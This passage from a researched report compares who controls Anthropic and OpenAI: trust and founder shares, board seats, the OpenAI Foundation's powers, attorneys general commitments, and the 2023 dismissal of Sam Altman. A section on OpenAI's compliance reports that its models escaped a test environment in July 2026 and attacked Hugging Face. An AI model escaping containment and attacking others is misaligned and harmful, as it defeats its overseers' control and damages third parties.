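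After that, class A holders elect the directors the trust does not, and the board becomes staggered. While the trust keeps its class T share, staggering adds little protection against a takeover, because a bidder who bought every class A share could still fill only three of the seven seats. Staggered terms would matter much more if the trust also lost its power. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Anthropic has prepared for that. If someone with no obligation to its mission acquired the class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. Anthropic's stated aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

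Sources differ on what makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Legal 500 links this status to the class F share, which Anthropic planned to issue just before the offering so that the exemptions would apply from the first day. The Standard and UA.News, which relay reports by Reuters and CNBC, attribute it to the trust's power to elect most of the board. If Reuters and CNBC are right, Anthropic can keep using the exemptions after the founders leave.

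Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee under this exemption. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the October filing were Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither comes from AI research. Hastings is the lead independent director and Daniela Amodei chairs the board, according to Financial Express.

### Who can overrule the trust

From the start, Anthropic allowed a supermajority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues describe this as one of three ways to change the trust or its powers. The trustees could also agree a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. The supermajority needed to act without the trustees would grow over time. Anthropic called this route a "failsafe" and justified it by the trust's experimental nature,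 but its 2023 announcement did not say how large the supermajority had to be.

Critics objected to the omission. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* mainly argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. Amazon and Google had invested billions, so it was reasonable to ask whether a few large investors could remove the trust once it became inconvenient.

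The September 2026 charter answered this only in part. According to loops, it has no provision that lets other shareholders override the trust, and converting the class T share into ordinary stock requires both the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. Any power to dissolve the trust would therefore be in the trust agreement. As of 7 October, Anthropic had not published that agreement or a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust to choose certain directors.

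The October prospectus made it clearer who could overrule the trust. thezvi reads it as letting the founders and employees do so together. This largely resolves the earlier worry about outside investors. Google and Amazon's class N shares do not ordinarily vote, and class A holders together have only 49.9% of the general vote. If the failsafe still requires a supermajority of that vote, outside investors cannot reach that threshold without the founders.

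How well the trustees are protected depends on the size of the required vote. The summary in thezvi gives no figure, and Libnanews reports only that the class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment. If the threshold were two-thirds of the general vote and the founders' 50.1% counted towards it, they would need about a third of class A votes, some of which they hold themselves. If the threshold were 85%, they would need about 70% of class A votes.

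Popular AI describes class E as voting on specified protections, so the employees' consent may be a separate requirement. If it is, they could protect the trust from the founders. The employees with the most votes would be those who had pledged the most stock to charity, so they would personally gain less than their colleagues from a higher share price. But employees work for the founders, and many presumably joined because they trusted them. So the people best placed to overrule the trust are mostly the people it oversees and their staff.

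### An attempt to dismiss the chief executive

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Brian Israel, then its general counsel, whether the same could happen there. TIME reported that he told them it could not. An Anthropic spokesperson said the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar crisis was possible.

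The trust still cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit confirmed from the prospectus. But it elected one of five directors in 2023 and can now elect four of seven, so Israel's assurance was stronger then than it would be today.

Suppose the trustees conclude that Dario Amodei is about to release a dangerous model and must be removed. They would first have to agree among themselves, relying partly on information from the company, and then find out whether the four directors in the trust's seats shared their view. If some did not, the trust could remove them and elect others, unless the unpublished voting agreement restricted its choice. If Daniela Amodei holds one of those seats, the trustees would almost certainly have to replace her.

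An empty trust seat would also be a problem, because the trust's three remaining directors could at best tie with the other three, and a motion to remove the chief executive would fail. Under the September charter, he can normally break a tie, but not when he has a conflict of interest, as he clearly would in a vote on his own job.

With all four seats filled, the motion could pass by four votes to three, so one defection would defeat it. The trustees could not order the directors they appointed to vote for it. Directors of a public benefit corporation have legal duties, including to shareholders, and each would have to decide independently whether the dismissal was right for the company. The trust could replace a director who refused, but this would take time and alert the founders.

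If the motion passed, Dario Amodei would lose his job as chief executive but keep his board seat, which would depend on the general vote that the founders control. He would also keep his vote on the class F share as long as he still met Founder LLC's eligibility conditions.

If Meta's board dismissed Zuckerberg, he could use his own votes to replace the directors and then return. Anthropic's founders could not do this, because the class F share has no vote on the trust's four seats. They could re-elect their allies to the other three seats and reject any merger or other plan that needed shareholders' approval. To reverse a dismissal, they would have to persuade one of the trust's directors, change the trustees' minds, or join with the employees to overrule the trust. Amodei would need the support of at least three other founders for anything that required the class F share.

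The founders and employees could also pressure the board by threatening to leave. OpenAI reinstated Altman after five days under pressure from Microsoft, other investors and its own staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Anthropic's employees have the same kind of leverage, as well as their class E votes. The trustees could therefore probably dismiss a chief executive who had lost the confidence of most of the founders and staff. They would find it much harder to dismiss one who still had that support, and a chief executive might well keep it while taking risks that fall on people outside the company.

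### How the founder share entered the prospectus

Anthropic confidentially submitted its first draft prospectus to the US securities regulator on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). It later released seven drafts, which Legal 500 compared. The first had no founder share, and the trust held control through its class T stock. A later draft added the founder share, called class F.

News of a founder share reached the press in September. The Next Web, relaying a report by The Information, described a new class of stock with more votes per share. The filing that Reuters saw later that month instead described a single share with a fixed percentage of the vote. Anthropic made the prospectus public on 26 October.

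The founder share shifted power to the founders mainly from investors, and the trust kept all its board seats. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, and holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected one. Now the founders normally decide all three of those elections, so they and the trust together choose the entire board. The founders are also in a stronger position in any dispute over the trust's future, because it would be hard to assemble a supermajority of the general vote against them.

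Anthropic explains the arrangement by saying that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their short- and long-term financial interests, and that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Founders who control the general vote can make such decisions without worrying that investors will elect directors to reverse them. The Straits Times noted that the arrangement spreads power among seven people, whereas SpaceX's concentrates it in Musk.

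The trust already gave Anthropic much of this protection, since investors could never have elected more than three of the seven directors. The founder share does more to stop investors from blocking a merger, passing a shareholder proposal or combining to overrule the trust. Anthropic has a good argument that it would be dangerous to give these powers to investors who cared only about returns. Its argument for giving them to the founders permanently is weaker, because Amodei and his colleagues also run the company and would be judging their own conduct.

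Protos objected that the public would have to take the founders' suitability on faith, since no shareholder vote could change it. Popular AI accepted that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick profits, but said that a small group's views on safety and acceptable use might shape Anthropic's Claude models for years. Anthropic warned investors that their interests might differ from those of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders, and said that no public company had used a directly comparable structure.

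Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, wrote a paper on for-profit companies that had given guardians of a social mission the power to override investors. In its coverage of the paper, Fortune (2026) counted three such companies: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where the arrangement failed; OpenAI, where it had already broken down once; and Anthropic.

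## OpenAI's nonprofit control

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation has no shareholders, and most of its directors also sit on the OpenAI Group board they appoint. Anthropic instead splits the power to choose directors between a trust and its founders.

### What the Foundation owns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and kept control of it. Investors' returns were capped, and according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, any profit above 100 times the value of their original holding would have gone to the nonprofit.

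In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let the for-profit run itself, leaving the nonprofit to fund work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan. OpenAI changed it after they intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The final version, completed on 28 October 2025, kept the nonprofit in control of the board but removed the limit on investors' returns.

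After the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

New investment has since reduced these percentages. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring, estimates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3%, worth around $190 billion.

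Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company they oversee, but OpenAI's Foundation has a very large one. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, presents this as an advantage. His *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) argues that if the company does well, the Foundation will have more to spend on its charitable work, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against AI's risks. Not For Private Gain's earlier *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) expressed concern that the warrant would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public needed caution. The Foundation's directors do not personally own its stake, but a charity with most of its wealth in one company has good reason to protect that company's share price.

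### What OpenAI's Class N stock does

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. (Anthropic's class N shares are unrelated.) The main public account of the stock's powers is the California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, it alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them.

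OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock that votes in board elections, with some exceptions for class B common stock;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that would particularly harm the Class N holder.

These approvals stop OpenAI Group's board from getting around the Foundation by issuing new votes or rewriting the rules.

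The memorandum calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole", but not its power to remove them. The Delaware announcement makes the same distinction, although Transformer's summary calls both powers sole. The difference comes from a clause in OpenAI Group's charter. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

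If the Foundation has a fraction s of the votes and opposes a removal, the fraction of all the remaining votes needed to reach two-thirds is:

(2/3) / (1 − s)

If the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their combined votes to carry out a removal it opposes. If it holds 22.3%, they would need about 86%. These figures assume that every ordinary share has one vote and that the threshold is based on all shares, including those not voted. With the stakes of October 2025, Microsoft could have blocked a removal that the Foundation opposed, because shareholders other than the two of them held only 47%.

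Shareholders who removed a director could not choose the replacement. OpenAI Group had nine directors in September 2026, so shareholders could remove up to three in a year, and the Foundation could then fill the seats with people with views similar to those of the directors removed. Not For Private Gain warned that investors might use this power against directors they considered too devoted to the mission. They could do so only if they agreed almost unanimously.

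The Class N stock also protects OpenAI from a takeover. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported in February 2025 that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile bid from Elon Musk. A bidder who bought every ordinary share still could not appoint any directors. The stock can therefore protect OpenAI's current leaders from a rival owner as well as protect the mission from investors.

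### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general secured 20 commitments in return for not objecting to the restructuring. One requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. On all other issues, they must balance the two, as directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation do on every issue.

OpenAI had not publicly defined "safety and security" when Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026. A decision on whether to release a model that could help criminals attack a hospital's computers would clearly fall under the rule. A decision to sell a model to an employer that plans to replace its call-centre staff probably would not, so directors could weigh the revenue. The rule therefore protects people exposed to accidents and misuse more than it protects workers who may lose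 their jobs. Not For Private Gain was also disappointed that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying.

The Safety and Security Committee makes these decisions on the Foundation's behalf. When OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Under the 2025 commitments, it must remain a committee of the Foundation and have a contractual right to approve OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. It can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

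The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The chair cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board but can attend all its meetings as an observer. He receives the information its directors regularly get, and anything else they are given about safety.

OpenAI also committed to having a majority of independent directors on OpenAI Group's board. Independent directors cannot work for the company, and the board itself must judge that they have no relationship that could compromise them. OpenAI further committed that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter would be serving only on the Foundation's board.

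The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission or a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock. The attorney general can hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to examine these changes. The Foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. Notice gives the attorney general time to object or go to court before a change takes effect, but not the power to veto it.

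### Who could dismiss the chief executive

Altman reportedly took no equity in the restructured company, so he cannot vote himself back into office as Mark Zuckerberg could at Meta. His position depends on the directors, who could dismiss him in two ways. Each requires a different group to agree.

OpenAI Group's board can dismiss Sam Altman directly, but a bylaw adopted in October 2025 requires the votes of two-thirds of the directors who are not employees, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. This information comes from court documents released by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and an expert witness for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

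Altman is the only employee among the nine directors. Removing him would require the votes of six of the other eight, so any three of them could block it.

The Foundation offers a way around those three. Its board grew to eleven in September 2026, so six directors are a majority. Suppose Kolter and the other director who serves only on the Foundation's board want Altman dismissed, and four of the eight non-employee directors of OpenAI Group agree. They would lose a vote on OpenAI Group's board, where they would have only four votes, but their six votes would be a majority at the Foundation. The Foundation could then replace two of Altman's supporters on OpenAI Group's board with people who favoured dismissal, and the next vote there would be six to two for dismissal.

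This assumes that the Foundation acts by simple majority and that its six directors are willing to replace colleagues who serve with them on both boards. The process would take longer than a single vote, giving Altman and his supporters time to respond. He would also remain a director of both organisations until the Foundation's board removed him.

No one outside the Foundation elects its directors. Bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the board add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. If that rule still applies, the directors choose their own colleagues and successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do. But Altman sits on the Foundation's board, so he has a vote on who oversees him, while Anthropic's chief executive is only consulted about new trustees.

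Investors cannot dismiss Altman as chief executive. The two-thirds vote in the charter could at most remove him from OpenAI Group's board. Affected workers and the wider public have no vote at any stage, although the Foundation exists for their benefit.

### Nearly the same people on both boards

All nine directors of OpenAI Group also sit on the Foundation's board, which has only two other members. Critics say this makes the Foundation's control largely nominal. To remove a director of OpenAI Group, the Foundation's board would have to act against one of its own members, usually over a decision that most of the board had made together.

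Not For Private Gain argued that if most of these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and remove them is "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. That power would still strengthen the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The overlap could leave OpenAI's leaders well protected from investors without making them answer to anyone else.

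Several directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, which is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot service Poe. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and the bank BNY, which both buy OpenAI's products. Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

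Not For Private Gain, which compiled this list, names no such ties for the other three directors of OpenAI Group: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. A vote to dismiss Altman needs six of the eight non-employee directors, so at least three of the five with commercial ties would have to support it. A majority of the people enforcing the mission could therefore lose something if OpenAI slowed down, though these ties do not prove that anyone would put business first.

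OpenAI responds that shared directors keep the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success aligned and "avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who run the business see its plans and problems as they arise, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to ask for information. The directors also have the same duty on both boards when it comes to safety and security, so their legal obligations don't conflict on those issues.

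The reply is less convincing outside safety and security. Directors who serve on both boards must give weight to profits when they act for OpenAI Group, but owe their duty to the mission and the public when they act for the Foundation. They might judge a decision to dismiss the chief executive over his general conduct, or to reject a profitable merger, differently in each role. The attorneys general responded by requiring annual training for these directors. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so the company helps teach the directors who oversee it what their duties are.

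In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. The Foundation says he attends OpenAI Group's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. He also advises a US government centre that tests AI models, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

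When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry as a whole was on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report). He thought he could help lower that risk from the inside.

Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's version of the commitment, which calls for two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board. Under California's version, however, at least one "current" director besides Kolter will serve only there. Read literally, that would require someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025 to leave OpenAI Group's board, and OpenAI also described an existing director making that move. A newcomer with Christiano's expertise and independence arguably serves the purpose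 better, but none of the directors who sat on both boards has had to leave one.

### How OpenAI has kept its commitments

Not For Private Gain reviewed all 20 commitments in September 2026, before Christiano's appointment. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, mainly because it had found no sign of a breach. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three and partially compliant on one, which covers efforts to protect teenagers and others. It left the remaining three open. The table gives its findings on the commitments most relevant to control.

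| Commitment | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove OpenAI Group's directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N stock |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Compliant | Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays |
| Major changes need the Foundation's written approval | Presumed compliant | No sign of a change without approval |
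| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | Safety incidents, especially the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI Group gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff for overseeing the company |
| Most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Commercial ties |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | The deadline was late October |
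| OpenAI Group reports publicly on its mission every year | To be determined | The first report was due around late October |

The best evidence that the safety committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. The public does not know which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee.

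The finding on the mission-only rule is harder to assess. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain notes that staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in June and advised that the tests did not need to stop. This is evidence of poor safety decisions, but it does not establish that directors put profit ahead of the mission, or that they knew about the problem. The committee's records might show whether either is true, but they were not public when the review appeared.

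The attack also showed a weakness in relying on control over releases, because it happened during testing. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops its models, so it could presumably have demanded safer tests if someone had told it about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. Сизов reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety.

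The complaint about resources has better support. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive. When a lawyer asked Taylor at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety". The Foundation can oversee OpenAI Group without doing its own safety research, but part-time directors who rely on the company's staff for information will find it hard to notice what those staff have missed.

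OpenAI had also not updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, to reflect the restructuring. The last update was in April 2025, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year. The framework therefore did not mention that the safety committee belonged to the Foundation, or that the committee could stop the release of a model that was within the framework's thresholds. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

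When they allowed the restructuring, both attorneys general promised to monitor OpenAI. Kathy Jennings of Delaware said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" on the public's behalf. Under the California memorandum, a committee of Foundation directors must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior executives of OpenAI Group must be available every quarter. The subjects of these meetings are not public, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the attorneys general have raised any of the review's complaints.

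### Control after a public listing

OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026 but said it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Vélez and Vince joined the boards in July, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their Wall Street experience to a possible listing in 2027. Altman said in September that the company would not rush to list (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In November, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he thought it would be ready to list in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

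The California memorandum does not end the Foundation's powers when OpenAI Group goes public. They last as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, and selling ordinary shares to the public would not dilute them. Not For Private Gain still asked OpenAI to confirm that these powers, and the safety committee's contractual rights, would continue after the company goes public. OpenAI could change the share structure before then if the Foundation agreed, as Anthropic did when it added a founder share to its draft prospectus.

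If OpenAI Group went public, it would presumably be a controlled company, since the Foundation chooses the whole board. But it could not use every exemption that controlled companies get. Its commitments to the attorneys general require a majority of independent directors and fully independent audit, pay and nominating committees, so OpenAI could not put an executive on its nominating committee as Anthropic has.

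The Foundation's power matters to investors because anyone who buys OpenAI shares would be investing in a company whose directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on some of its most important decisions. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, urged the US securities regulator to make OpenAI fully disclose the risks of nonprofit control, according to 中财网's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

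A stock market listing could gradually make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors without the Foundation's support. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, they would need about 78% of their combined votes, down from 90% in October 2025. They might still struggle to get that many, because many small investors do not vote and the threshold may be based on all shares, including those not voted. The Foundation would still choose every replacement.

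The Foundation's directors could also give up the Class N stock, a decision the memorandum leaves to them. That would presumably count as a change of control, so they would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. If the attorney general believed that they were betraying the Foundation's mission, the attorney general would have to go to court to stop them.

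## When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. No shareholder could overrule them, and Altman had no special voting rights to block the decision. Four days later the directors agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

### The board's authority and its case

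The nonprofit governed everything OpenAI did, including the for-profit business Microsoft had invested in, as OpenAI (2023) stated when it announced the dismissal. The nonprofit's directors had no duty to increase investors' profits, and the independent directors held no equity.

The board had six members. They included Altman and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Altman's opponents needed four votes, a majority, to remove him and Brockman from the board, and they had exactly four.

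Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025, he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

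Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed her accounts and did not check them with the other people involved.

The public learned almost none of this at the time. The board gave no examples when it announced Altman's dismissal. It said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, and that they had lost confidence in him.

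### From dismissal to reinstatement

The directors told Murati on the evening of 16 November that she would be interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon the next day and published their statement immediately. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents, found that Murati had told Microsoft of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of it. Brockman lost his board seat but was to stay on as president. He resigned that day, as did the head of research and several other researchers.

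Over the weekend the directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever testified that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call and were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very quickly. He opposed a merger and recalled Toner as the director most in favour. Microsoft could probably have blocked the deal anyway, because its 2019 investment agreement gave it an effective veto over mergers.

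On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati, who had been pressing for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that by Monday nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, had signed a letter to the board. They threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then stepped down. They also asked for two new lead independent directors, naming Will Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter.

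OpenAI announced an agreement late on Tuesday. Taylor became chair of a three-person board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman formally returned on 29 November, as Fortune (2023) reported, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats then, but Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when it also elected three new directors.

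### How staff, money and computing power reversed the decision

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat credible. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. The letter's signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring the team would cost roughly $25 billion, nearly twice what it had pledged to invest in OpenAI. That would have matched the employees' pay and the shares they had been promised but had not yet earned.

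The offer therefore let employees leave together without giving up most of what they stood to gain by staying. Each employee would otherwise have had to gamble on what colleagues would do, but now the greater risk was being one of the few left at a nearly empty company.

Employees also had money at stake in OpenAI's survival. A pending sale would let them cash in some of their shares, and TIME reported that the dismissal seemed likely to sink a valuation of more than $80 billion. The letter does not show how many people signed for financial reasons. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own equity.

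OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power as well as money. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, and Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had a position in the AI under development if OpenAI had imploded, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The directors could have kept legal control of OpenAI while Microsoft hired its staff and continued the work on its own computers.

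This weakened the directors' last option, letting the company fail. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible for a charity meant to benefit humanity if the company has become dangerous. But most of the staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit in control, so OpenAI's collapse might not have made anyone outside it safer.

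The directors also failed to win over the people whose support they needed. The newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that McCauley and other directors had heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

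Altman's position shows how a leader can be protected from removal in practice without any legal right to stay. Those who can dismiss a chief executive may depend on staff, investors and suppliers who would leave with that person. In a podcast interview discussed at the OpenAI trial, Altman said the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. He clarified in court that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

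The same pressures can also force out leaders who have the votes. *Ousted*, by Aran and Pollman, describes founders who controlled their companies but resigned as chief executive because of poor results, legal trouble, or pressure from employees and the public. It also notes that venture capitalists often get more influence from being able to withhold the next round of funding than from their votes. Supervoting shares would not have helped Altman much if his staff and Microsoft had wanted him gone.

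### The law firm's review and later testimony

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had accurately described its reasons in public. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

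WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. The firm also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That is a low bar for keeping him, since very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive. The directors had to decide whether they could still rely on what he told them.

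OpenAI did not publish the full report. Taylor told reporters the review had also concluded that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation. Text messages released in Musk's lawsuit show that Altman had proposed both men for the new board and suggested that Taylor handle the investigation. Neither was obviously an ally. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned Altman that it was "too risky" to let Summers decide his future, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. Even so, an investigation of a chief executive is less convincing when he helped choose the people overseeing it.

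Former directors have since given more detail under oath. Toner testified that no single event caused the dismissal, and described a pattern of behaviour relating to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). McCauley described repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour. Murati said that he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman rejected testimony depicting him as dishonest.

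The testimony suggests that safety mattered indirectly, even if no dangerous product prompted the dismissal. Directors cannot oversee safety well if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about risky models. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release from Twitter, which McCauley called "extremely concerning". Altman replied that the board had discussed a chat product for months and that the release used existing technology. McCauley also said that the directors doubted what Altman was telling them when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

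Some of the specific allegations are weaker. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying about the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model, but Sutskever acknowledged in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through it. He had relied on Murati's account, and said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. When he testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

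### Mistake, commercial pressure or accountability to staff

One explanation is that the board had a case and handled it badly. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors lacked board experience, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Nadella called the affair "amateur city". A fuller inquiry and a published list of reasons might have kept some employees on the directors' side, or at least given Shear grounds to defend them.

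But a clearer explanation from the board might not have persuaded hundreds of employees with jobs and equity at stake. Even Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever, who had compiled it, signed the letter demanding his return. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

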